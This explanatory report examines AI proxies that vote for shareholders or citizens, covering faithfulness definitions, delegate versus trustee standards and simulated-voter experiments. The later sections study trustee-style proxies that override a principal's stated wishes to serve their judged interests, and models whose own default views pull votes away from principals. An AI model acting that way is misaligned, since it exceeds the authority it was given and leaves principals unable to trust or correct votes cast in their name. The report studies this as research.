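# Whether AI proxies vote as their principals would, and whether user feedback makes trust in them accurate

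## What is an AI proxy, and how does it cast a vote?

An AI proxy is a software agent that votes, bargains or argues in the name of one person, its *principal*, using what it has learned of that person's values. At company meetings, a proxy is someone authorised to vote for an absent shareholder. Most current AI proxies are built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most are also designed for votes that people already have a right to cast but often don't, such as those on shareholder resolutions, ballot measures and the decisions of online organisations.

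### One vote from start to finish

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple design for such a vote. The design is for people who own shares through a mutual fund, which pools many investors' money and usually votes all the shares itself. One of the paper's examples is an investor who generally supports climate measures but makes exceptions for the industry she works in. Suppose she works in shipping and has $1,000 in a fund that owns stock in a freight company, whose shareholders must vote on a proposal to set emissions targets.

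The fund begins by asking what she thinks. Fulay and colleagues recommend some background questions, some multiple-choice questions on themes likely to come up, and open-ended questions about her reasons. They expect long interviews to improve the predictions, as they did in earlier work on survey answers. Her answers, stored as text, become her *preference record*. One line might be "favours emissions targets, except in shipping".

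When the freight company's proposal arrives, software puts it in a prompt, the text that a language model receives, along with her record and the question of whether she would approve. The model estimates the probability that a shareholder with preferences x approves proposal p, which Fulay and colleagues write as P(y = 1 | x, p). The fund uses the same model for every investor and changes only the record. It could instead fine-tune the model (train it further) on individual investors' past choices. That may improve its predictions, but a model fine-tuned only on environmental votes may do badly on executive pay.

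Suppose the model estimates her approval at 0.4. The fund weights each investor's answer by that investor's share of the money, and the result can depend on whether it rounds the answers first. Suppose there are two other investors, one with $6,000 and an estimated approval of 0.45, the other with $3,000 and 0.9. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so a fund that votes with the majority votes in favour. If the fund first rounds each answer to a yes or a no, only the $3,000 investor counts as a yes, support drops to 30% and the fund votes against. Fulay and colleagues allow either method.

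The shipping worker then receives a notice of how her proxy voted and why. She may find that it misapplied her objection to targets that would eliminate jobs, since these targets would not. She can explain this, fix the line in her record, or report that she has changed her mind. Such corrections are called *feedback*. Because the notice comes after the decision, her feedback helps with later votes but can't change this one.

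If she would have voted yes, the proxy's no was an *unfaithful vote*, one the principal would not have cast. A single unfaithful vote may be an isolated mistake, but *drift* is a gap between proxy and principal that grows over time. For example, she might leave shipping for a hospital job and forget about her record, while her views move further each year from what she told the interviewer.

Fulay and colleagues propose all this but did not build or test it. The political scientist Andy Hall has tried the middle steps on himself, as described in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He worked with Claude to write up his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. He then gave his agent a real proposal asking Microsoft to report on human-rights risks in its AI systems, which he chose because reasonable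 people disagree about it sharply. The agent recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. That's encouraging, but it is only one proposal, and Hall does not report writing down his own vote before he saw the agent's, so the agent's argument may have partly persuaded him.

### Advisers, mediators and simulations

Hall kept the vote for himself, so on that occasion his agent was an adviser rather than a proxy. An adviser can summarise a proposal and recommend a choice, but nothing happens until the voter acts, whereas a proxy's choice counts unless somebody steps in. A voter who accepts every recommendation without reading it is effectively using a proxy. Advice is already common, and Hall and two colleagues estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice. Delegated voting is much further off. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025),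 an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, presents advice on ballot measures as an extension of websites that already match voters to candidates, and describes a proxy that casts the ballot as far more speculative.

An AI mediator works with what people themselves say. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a group's written opinions and drafts statements that the group might agree on. Participants still have to write, read and come back as the discussion moves. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Habermolt* that the number of people who can take part therefore depends on human attention.

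Simulations, often called "digital twins", remove that limit because they don't require people to take part. A researcher gives a model a profile of a person or a population and studies its output, perhaps to test a hypothesis or try out a policy. The technique can be the same as a proxy's, including the interview and the prompt, but the simulated person has authorised nothing and usually cannot see or correct the output. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, grant that an agent able to predict a person's preferences does not automatically have that person's authority to act. A proxy needs both. If it predicts wrongly, it can cast a wrong vote in someone's name, whereas the same error in a simulation would only add noise to a researcher's data.

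### Why people want proxies

People face more decisions than they have attention for. Hall's example is the November 2024 California ballot, which had ten statewide propositions and a 128-page official guide, as well as votes on judges, school boards and water districts. Most voters he knows study the top of the ballot, skim a few propositions, and guess or leave blanks after that. Shareholders have hundreds of proposals a year to consider and even less reason to read them, since each owns too small a share of a company to change the result. This is usually called "rational apathy". *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that individual investors cast about 30% of their votes, while institutions cast about 77%.

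Fixing these problems does not require AI. Since September 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, have cleared programmes in which a shareholder gives one standing instruction to vote with the company's board at every meeting. Exxon Mobil obtained the first clearance, and Goldman Sachs and Tesla followed a year later. These programmes were little used in the 2026 voting season, according to Hunter. The fund manager Vanguard (2026) instead lets investors pick a ready-made voting policy for their share of a fund. Only 2% of eligible investors opted in to its early pilot, but participation has since grown more than sixfold and passed half a million people in September 2026.

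Both schemes save attention, and they may be enough for many investors. But neither can accommodate the shipping worker's exception, because she must accept all of the board's view or all of somebody else's policy. The activist investor James McRitchie has made a related complaint about the board-following programmes. He wants standing instructions that investors could build around their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. Unlike a simple rule, an AI proxy might spare people the reading and still vote on their particular mixture of views. If it fails to reflect that mixture, the simple rule is the better choice, because it is cheaper and much easier to check.

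Fulay and colleagues hope for a more ambitious proxy that would eventually vote as its principal would after studying the question properly. That vote can conflict with the one she would cast today.

### From augmented democracy to the systems of 2026

The idea predates the language models that now make it practical. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which every citizen would have a software agent that learned their views and could vote on legislation in place of an elected politician. He returned to the idea in 2024 with Gudiño and Grandi, using language models as the agents.

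As of late 2026, many organisations talk about AI in voting, but very few let it vote for an individual. The largest system in the discussion is JPMorgan's Proxy IQ. In January 2026 the bank's asset-management arm replaced the outside firms that advised it on shareholder votes with its own AI platform, which was to manage votes and analyse data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. The platform is in use, but not as anyone's personal proxy. It gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, a law-firm memorandum by Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026). Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026), staff do the voting, and for American companies they may consult only in-house research. Their stated aim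 is to serve what the firm judges to be its clients' best interest, which may differ from what any one client would choose.

Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment-management division, said in January 2026 that investment advisers may use AI to help with voting decisions, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment. He was speaking for himself, according to NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*.

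Blockchain organisations have made more ambitious plans. Their members vote with digital tokens, often on how to spend a shared treasury, and many never vote. House of Stake, the body that runs votes for the NEAR blockchain network, said in its launch announcement that the third phase of its plans would include "autonomous delegates", agents that would learn users' values and vote on their behalf. Some agents would each represent thousands of users, which departs from the idea of one proxy per person. The published programme for April to December 2026 covers treasury policy and faster proposals but not AI delegates, so they remain a plan.

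NEAR's most committed members may not want AI proxies. By late March 2026, 425 addresses had locked up tokens to vote, and only 139 of those had delegated to another address, according to House of Stake's own figures. But people who lock up tokens to vote are hardly typical, and a proxy would presumably appeal most to those who never locked up any.

In 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed giving each member a personal agent that would vote on the many routine questions and consult the member on some of the others. This too is an idea, not a running system.

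Personal proxies already operate on a small scale in public deliberation. Habermolt, the website that Low and Duys built with colleagues, lets a user's agent join debates and rank proposed statements while the user is away. For shareholders, personal proxies are still only a proposal, apart from Hall's one-man trial. SEC staff guidance of October 2026 may permit them, since it allows companies' standing-instruction programmes, with certain caveats, to let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI proxy could be that third party.

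### The difficulty with delegating

The shipping worker now has a notice saying that her proxy voted against emissions targets at the freight company, with a paragraph of reasons. To know whether she would have voted the same way, she has to do the work she appointed a proxy to avoid: read the proposal, work out what the targets would cost and whom they would affect, and make up her mind.

Other checks take less of her attention, but each has a weakness. She could read only the explanation, but even a fluent explanation in her own terms can leave out something that would have made her reject the vote. She could look closely at a few votes and trust the rest, which works if those few resemble the others and if she decides how she would vote before she sees what the proxy did. A version of this suggestion in AI Frontiers has the proxy guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with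 her, so that both the proxy's settings and her sense of its reliability improve. This again takes some of her attention, and how much is enough would have to be tested.

Or she could ignore the notices. Low and Duys came to think that getting people to return and check their agents is at least as hard as representing them faithfully, particularly when the stakes are low. An elected politician's constituents mostly don't check the voting record either, but they can rely to some extent on opponents and journalists, who read it for their own reasons and complain publicly about what they find. A personal proxy has one principal, and if she doesn't look at its votes, probably nobody else will.

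## What does it mean to vote as the principal would?

The shipping worker's proxy voted against the freight company's emissions targets. Whether that vote was unfaithful depends on whether we imagine her voting on what she already thinks, after reading the proposal, or after talking it over with other shareholders. Fulay and colleagues point out that an investor may vote differently in each case.

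### Three votes on one proposal

A shareholder can usually vote for a proposal, vote against it or abstain, so all three answers can differ. Suppose the worker opens the ballot on her phone during a break. She sees only the title, assumes that emissions targets will eliminate jobs at sea, and votes against the proposal.

If she has a free evening, she reads the proposal. The targets would apply only to ships the company orders from now on, and no crew would lose work, so she votes in favour.

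Now suppose she also spends a day discussing it with other shareholders. A retired port engineer says the new ships will need a fuel her home port cannot supply, so the company may move its routes. Another investor replies that the port has applied for money to build a fuel terminal. She can't tell who is right, so she abstains.

All three votes are hers. A proxy that votes against the targets matches the first but not the other two, so "votes as she would" means little until the proxy's designer specifies how much she is assumed to know and whom she has talked to.

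The vote she would cast now is the easiest to test, because someone can ask her before she sees what the proxy did. But a proxy that matches it will copy her mistake about the jobs. Matching the vote she would cast after reading the proposal avoids the mistake, but a designer can test that only if she reads at least some proposals. The vote after deliberation has the further problem that it depends on who else takes part. Without the engineer, she might still have voted yes, so there may be no single vote she would cast after deliberating.

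These differences are common enough to matter. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial changes in the group's average opinion are not unusual. People also don't all move the same way. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that participants changed places relative to one another. A designer therefore can't predict the worker's considered vote by adding the average change to her present one.

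Reading may change people's views more than discussion does. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they took in information than during the formal discussion. This was only one jury, but if it is typical, a proxy that could predict how people would vote after reading would capture much of what deliberation adds.

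### Can a model predict a change of mind?

Fulay and colleagues hope for a proxy that predicts considered votes, and they connect this hope with *extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would choose if they were better informed and more rational. So far, models have done badly at predicting how reading and discussion change people's views.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 registered voters received balanced briefings and deliberated. They gave five language models the participants' demographic profiles and asked for answers before and after the same briefings. The clearest failures were on questions about supporters of the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile toward them, while the participants simulated by GPT-5.1 became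 0.50 points more hostile. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 got the direction right but exaggerated the change at least fivefold, and DeepSeek V3's answers barely changed.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which only read the briefings, while the humans also talked to one another. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and they had 13 demographic facts about each person, whereas a proxy would have an interview. These limitations explain less well what happened in a second test, when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. The people simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, a change that learning about policy could not have caused.

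Newer models have a similar problem with discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put agents running on six models, including GPT-6-sol, into groups of six to debate Korean policy questions. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then repeated the debates but showed each agent only its own earlier turns. For five of the six models, the groups' final positions were, on average, nearly the same as in the original debates, so much of the apparent persuasion occurred even when agents couldn't see what others said.

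Jang and colleagues also compared agents with a real case. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, and its organisers surveyed people before they received any materials, after they had studied them, and after they had deliberated. Those surveys correspond closely to the shipping worker's three votes. The researchers built agents from 498 respondents' answers to the first survey. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how they changed.

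A proxy that votes as its principal "would on reflection" is therefore guessing, with little evidence. Fulay and colleagues suggest that researchers explore ways to show her the proxy's reasoned conclusion and let her accept or reject it. That is safer than casting the vote without asking her, although a persuasive explanation could lead her to accept a wrong guess.

### Substituted judgment

Doctors and courts face a version of this question when a patient cannot speak. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, a surrogate, often a relative, decides as the patient would have decided. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes how most legal statutes rank this standard among others. The surrogate follows the patient's written instructions if there are any, and otherwise tries to reconstruct the patient's own decision. If that is impossible, perhaps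 because the surrogate never knew the patient, the surrogate turns to the patient's best interests, which depend on what a reasonable person would want.

The usual justification for substituted judgment is respect for autonomy. People should keep their say over their treatment even when they can no longer express it. *An Ethical Façade?* gives the example of Earle Spring, a patient who had never clearly said whether he would want treatment. His family believed he would have chosen to stop it, and the court applied substituted judgment to his case.

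Like a surrogate who has no written instructions, an AI proxy must infer what its principal would decide from the information it has about her, because her preference record rarely covers the exact proposal. If it instead voted for whatever was good for her, it would be acting as a trustee rather than her delegate.

Substituted judgment is also closer to the vote after reading than to the vote on the phone. The surrogate asks what the patient would have decided given this illness and these treatments, even if the patient never considered them while well.

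The comparison is limited because a proxy can ask its principal, whereas nobody can ask a surrogate's patient. The proxy guesses to save its principal time, and she can check the guess and overrule it. Its errors are therefore easier to discover than a surrogate's, and its designer has less excuse for never having it ask.

### A formal definition

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a faithful representative as one whose participation leads to a group decision equivalent to the one the group would have reached if the principal had taken part.

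They start with a set of participants, each with preferences over the possible outcomes. A participant's *behaviour*, π, gives the probability of each action u in each state x, where the state includes everything that has happened so far. An action might be a ballot or a written comment. The *mechanism*, τ, takes the current state and everyone's actions and produces the next state. The *outcome*, ω, is the final state. An ordinary election has only one step, in which the ballots are the actions, the counting rule is the mechanism, and the outcome is whether the proposal passes.

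Let π* be how all the participants would really behave, and π̃ be how the group behaves when proxies replace one or more of them. Jarrett and colleagues consider three ways the two might be equivalent.

The strictest definition requires the proxy and the principal to behave the same way in every state, so that π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every action u and state x. A proxy that meets it is called a *digital clone*. A clone of someone who makes spelling mistakes must make them just as often.

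A second definition compares the proxies with the people one step ahead. A function Q scores a state and the actions people take in it. From any point in the process, the expected score at the next step must be the same with the proxies as with the people, for every scoring function in a chosen set 𝒬 and every mechanism in a chosen set 𝒯.

The third definition requires only that the final outcome have the same expected payoff, again for every mechanism and payoff function in the chosen sets.

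Each definition admits everything that the stricter ones admit:

clones ⊆ same effect at each step ⊆ same expected payoff at the end

A clone has the same effect as its principal at each step. If a proxy has the same effect at each step, repeating the argument from the last step back to the first shows that the expected final payoff is the same too. But a proxy can satisfy the third definition without satisfying the second. Suppose a mediator responds to what a comment means and ignores its style. A proxy that rewrites every comment in the same flat prose will not affect the final payoff, but some scoring function could still detect the change of style along the way.

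Jarrett and colleagues choose the third, because it forgives differences that don't matter to the result. Their measure of how far a proxy falls short is:

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ ∈ 𝒯 and Q ∈ 𝒬 of ℒ( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

For each mechanism and payoff function, ℒ measures the discrepancy between the expected payoff with the real people and the expected payoff with the proxies. The score is the largest of these discrepancies. Despite the name "representativity", a lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

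The formula takes π* as given. It can measure how well a proxy matches the worker's vote on the phone or her vote after reading, but someone must first choose which of the two to use as π*.

### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested proxies on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Groups of three to five people in the UK each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. The mediator drafted a group statement, each person wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the draft. The data covered 1,662 of these discussions and 2,290 people.

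The proxies wrote only the critiques. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on 1,332 discussions. They tested the models on the other 330, which involved different people and questions. Each prompt included the person's opinion on the current question, the draft, and what the person had written about other questions. In earlier trials with the smaller model, that past writing improved predictions far more than demographic facts did.

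The experiment compared the trained models' critiques with the people's real critiques and with critiques from the same models without the extra training. A separate model measured payoffs by estimating how strongly each person would agree with the revised statement. Compared with the real critiques, those from the models without the extra training significantly lowered estimated agreement, while those from the trained models lowered it little or not at all, even when proxies replaced the whole group.

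Replacing only one person is an easy test, as a second measure shows. A larger model, PaLM 2, compared each revised statement with the one produced from the real critiques. When a proxy replaced one person, it hardly mattered which model wrote the critique. Even the untrained 1-billion-parameter model came within 13% of the best possible result. When proxies replaced everyone, that gap grew to 30%, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the rest. Jarrett and colleagues think replacing one person made so little difference probably because the mediator tends to give little weight to critiques that differ from the others, so one proxy's critique could be quite wrong and barely change the final statement.

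One participant, for example, supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The larger trained model's critique included the same warning. The smaller model's critique contained only agreement with the draft and praise for capturing the nuances of the issue. If the mediator would have ignored the warning, both critiques lead to the same statement and count as faithful, even though the smaller model's critique left out the participant's main reservation.

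The experiment also tried only one mediator, whereas the formula takes the worst result across a set of mechanisms. Nobody asked the participants whether the critiques represented their views. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the firmest basis for any notion of a representative, and that they intend their models for simulation, not to replace people in real decisions. The work first appeared at a workshop in 2023, so current models would probably write better critiques, but a mediator that ignores unusual critiques would still make the test lenient.

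### A flipped ballot in a 70 to 31 vote

The definition is just as lenient in an election. Suppose 101 shareholders with one vote each decide a proposal by majority rule and would approve it 70 to 31. The shipping worker would have been one of the 70, but her proxy votes no, so the proposal passes 69 to 32 instead. The expected payoff is unchanged, so the flipped vote is faithful under the definition. Her proxy could vote against her in every lopsided election and still be rated perfectly faithful.

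Jarrett and colleagues' formula avoids this if the set of mechanisms is large enough. Give the proposal a payoff of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and compare three voting rules:

| Voting rule | Expected payoff with her yes | Expected payoff with the proxy's no | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority decides | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One ballot, drawn at random, decides | 70/101 ≈ 0.693 | 69/101 ≈ 0.683 | about 0.01 |
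| Passing requires 70 yes votes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula takes the largest discrepancy, so the proxy's score is 1, the worst possible here. If she had been one of the 31 and her proxy had voted yes, a rule that required 71 votes would have shown the mismatch in the same way.

A test can miss errors that cancel out, even if it uses a long list of voting rules. Suppose one yes voter's proxy votes no and one no voter's proxy votes yes. The total is still 70 to 31. Every rule that ignores who cast each ballot gives the same result, so the pair of proxies scores zero even though both voted wrongly. To catch this, a tester would have to replace one person at a time with a proxy or include rules that give people different weights.

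Adding mechanisms also makes the definition stricter. If one mechanism copies every comment word for word into the final decision, a difference in style changes the outcome and counts against the proxy. With enough mechanisms of this kind, only a near-clone of the principal can pass, and the advantage of looking at outcomes disappears. Testers also can't try every possible mechanism, so the score depends on which ones they pick, and the worst result may come from a voting rule that no company would adopt.

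For a yes-or-no vote, it is simpler to compare the principal's ballot with the proxy's. Little is lost by requiring an exact match, because a yes or no can't be worded in different ways. The share of decisions on which the two ballots match is the *agreement rate*. Jarrett and colleagues' approach is more useful when a proxy writes or bargains, because different words can then serve the principal equally well.

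### What if she has no settled preference?

Comparing ballots still assumes that the principal has a definite vote to match. In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that the way they are asked affects the result.

The best-known evidence is the *preference reversal*. When offered two bets, many people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the large one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* treats choosing and pricing as equivalent ways of asking what someone prefers. Under the usual theory of rational choice, both should give the same ranking, but the rankings differ systematically.

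A proxy's interview could run into the same problem. The shipping worker might prefer no targets when asked to choose, but give the targets the higher score when asked to rate both options out of ten. A proxy that learned from her choice would vote no and one that learned from her ratings would vote yes, and it isn't clear that either would be wrong.

Sometimes the principal may have no stable view for a proxy to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse. On some issues, the answers people gave months apart were so weakly related that many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Technical shareholder proposals seem likely to produce many of them.

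The proxy can also help create the preference it is supposed to match. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that testing only whether an AI system satisfies the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects their choices from one that shapes what they want. Hall's agent may have shaped his preference when it recommended a vote on the Microsoft proposal.

One reply is that some preferences are more settled than others. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with related attitudes. A proxy's designer could check for some of these by asking the worker the same question months later in different words. Checking for consistency can change results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on which prompts are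 harmful, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

An unsettled preference may still lean one way. Suppose the worker would vote yes three times out of four, depending on how and when someone asks. Jarrett and colleagues' definition allows for this because it describes behaviour by probabilities. But a proxy that copied her probabilities, voting yes at random three times out of four, would match her only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. A proxy that always voted yes would match her 75% of the time. The second proxy seems better for her, but if every investor in a fund were like her, it would turn a three-to-one split into unanimous support. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that we can't tell from the probabilities alone whether she is weighing real considerations, reacting to the wording, or answering a question on which she has no view.

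Constructing a preference may still be worthwhile if people do it carefully. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable. An interview could do the same for the worker by asking how many jobs she would accept losing for a given cut in emissions. This takes more of her time, and it gives whoever writes the questions some influence over her answers.

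### Matching values instead of answers

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people construct their preferences, and argue that they construct them from reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person judges the options by each of her values separately, trades those judgments off against one another where she can, and then acts.

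This makes the shipping worker look more consistent than her votes suggest. Suppose she has two relevant values, cutting emissions and protecting seafarers' livelihoods. When she voted on her phone, she believed the targets would cost jobs, and she gave the jobs more weight. After reading, she saw no conflict between the two values, but after the discussion she was no longer sure. She voted three different ways because her beliefs about the proposal changed, while her values stayed the same. A proxy that knew her values and had read the proposal could have voted yes without simulating her change of mind.

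Medical practice offers some support for this approach. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* says that a surrogate should ideally know which treatments the patient would want or, more generally, what type of life the patient endorsed. In English law, the formal test is the patient's best interests, but *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* explains that decision-makers must consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the patient.

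Values can be tested too, though not with a single vote. A tester could give the worker and her proxy three versions of the proposal, with no job losses, fifty and five hundred, and see whether they change their votes at the same point. A proxy that voted no on all three would match her whenever she voted no, but it would fail the test because it had learned "no targets in shipping" and not the reason for her votes.

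She may be unable to decide on some versions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values have no common scale, so a person can think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. In their view, a good assistant then helps the person understand the choice and leaves the decision to her, rather than pretending to know the answer. For a proxy, that would mean abstaining or asking her.

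The main drawback is that values leave a proxy a lot of discretion. "Protect livelihoods" could justify voting against the targets, to save today's jobs, or voting for them, to keep the company in business under future climate laws. Both explanations would sound like her. To predict which one she would accept, the proxy needs examples of her decisions on real proposals, including a few where her values conflicted.

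## Should a proxy follow a person's stated wishes or their interests?

A proxy could know exactly how the shipping worker would vote and still have reason to think that the vote would harm her. Suppose she has told it to oppose every emissions target in shipping to protect jobs. But the freight company's largest customers plan to drop any carrier without such targets, and her job depends on those customers. A proxy following the *delegate standard* would vote no, as she asked, while one following the *trustee standard* would vote yes because it judges that the targets would serve her better.

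### Burke's argument and Pitkin's answer

The best-known defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774). Bristol had just elected him to Parliament, and his fellow member had supported letting voters give binding instructions. Burke replied that a representative should give voters' wishes great weight and always put their interests ahead of his own. He said that a representative also owes voters his own judgment, and betrays them if he gives it up to follow their views.

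Burke objected to binding instructions because they settle a vote before the debate, so the people who decide don't hear the arguments. He also argued that Parliament acts for the whole nation, so a member should not promote a local interest that conflicts with the good of everyone else.

The first reason applies well to an AI proxy, which has read the proposal while its principal usually hasn't. The second applies poorly, because a trustee of Burke's kind might vote against the worker for the good of the country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Andrew Rehfeld's distinction between whose good a representative aims at and whose judgment the representative uses. An AI trustee would aim at one person's good but use its own judgment about how to achieve it.

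Burke acted on his principle, and by 1780 he had displeased the voters so much that he could not win again. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from a patron.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that both sides are right. A representative must really act, but the person represented must in some sense be acting through the representative. She concluded that representatives should promote their principals' interests in a way the principals don't object to. A representative need not follow every wish, but the principals' wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

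Pitkin's account allows a proxy to vote against the worker's instructions occasionally, if it can give her good reasons, but not to vote regularly against what she wants. A trustee proxy also needs some way to identify a person's objective interests, and according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Pitkin never adequately explained how to do this.

### Authorisation and accountability

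Pitkin also described a formal side of representation, made up of *authorisation*, which gives a representative the right to act, and *accountability*, which lets the people represented hold the representative to account afterwards. Neither guarantees good votes, but a proxy can lack both even if it predicts a person's votes accurately. For example, if a data broker built a model that predicted the worker's votes perfectly from her purchases and then sent in her ballot, it would be acting without her authorisation, and she would have no way to stop it from doing so again.

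Whether a vote is authorised also depends on whether the proxy is meant to follow the person's stated wishes or their interests. If the worker appointed her proxy to vote as she says, a vote that overrides her stated wishes to serve her interests exceeds the proxy's authority, even when it benefits her.

Kun (2025) says in *Can AI be Accountable?* that an agent is accountable to people who can ask about its actions, discuss the answers and impose sanctions. Low and colleagues' debate website, Habermolt, partly meets this standard. Users can edit or withdraw an opinion that their agent has submitted, or tell the agent to rewrite it. An edit makes the site recalculate the group's result, whereas a company won't rerun a shareholder vote for one investor.

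Sanctions are also weaker against software. Burke knew he could lose his seat, but the worker's ability to delete her proxy does not make it more careful. A penalty would have to fall on the company that runs the proxy, and Fulay and colleagues, in their proposal for shareholder proxies, describe the law on this as uncertain.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has argued that sanctions often fail with politicians too. She suggests that voters put more effort into choosing representatives who already share their aims, and then expect those representatives to explain what they do. That approach suits AI proxies, since a principal can test a proxy on practice ballots before appointing it.

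### An experiment with simulated voters

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2026) tested how much a model's votes depend on whether it follows a person's stated wishes or their interests. The study's voters were 100 imaginary Americans whose biographies GPT-4o wrote: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku each voted on every person's behalf.

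The votes covered ten topics without an expert consensus, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. They also covered five topics with an expert consensus: carbon emissions, genetically modified (GM) food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. Each topic had two opposed wordings, so a consistent voter who said yes to one would normally say no to the other.

For the delegate votes, the researchers asked the model to predict how the person would vote. For the trustee votes, they asked it to score from 0 to 100 how good each result would be for the person. Half of the trustee prompts asked for a short-term score S and a long-term score L. If w is the weight on the long term, the value of a yes is:

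U(yes) = (1 − w) × S(yes) + w × L(yes)

The value of a no has the same form, and the trustee picks the option with the higher value. The other prompts asked for scores in six successive five-year periods, from u₀ to u₅, and the researchers combined them by exponential discounting:

U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The distant future counts almost as much as the present when α is close to 1, but only the first few years matter much when α is small.

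One of the imaginary voters is Maria, a Republican who lives with her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude voted no on universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. No wins by 70 to 58 if the long term has a weight of 0.2, and yes wins by 67 to 55 if the weight is 0.8. The trustee vote switches to yes once the long term counts for more than half, but Maria's biography gives no indication of how much it should count.

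The researchers also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether it would support each policy. Its answer is the *model default*, which can lead even a delegate to vote differently from its principal. The table shows how often votes matched the default on the topics without a consensus.

| Model | Delegate | Trustee favouring the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
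| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for increasing immigration, for example, rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. The defaults leaned liberal, so the Republican profiles changed most. Their votes matched the default 19% of the time with delegates and nearly 62% with trustees. For Democrats, the match rate fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. People earning under $50,000 also shifted much more than those earning over $100,000.

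On topics with an expert consensus, trustee votes were usually closer to the experts' view. Under trustee voting, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with experts across the five topics rose from 68% to 87%. Agreement rose by 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 4 points for Claude Haiku.

GPT-4o mini did worse as a trustee than as a delegate on these topics. It voted to allow GM food every time, but when the researchers reversed the wording, it voted to ban GM food 97% of the time. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was not capable enough to produce reliable scores. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably vote more consistently. But greater capability may not narrow the gap between delegate and trustee. On the topics without a consensus, the larger model from each company showed the bigger gap.

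### What expert agreement can settle

Experts can tell a voter whether GM food is safe to eat. If she opposes it only because she thinks it will poison her, and the experts find it safe, a vote for it probably serves her better by her own standards.

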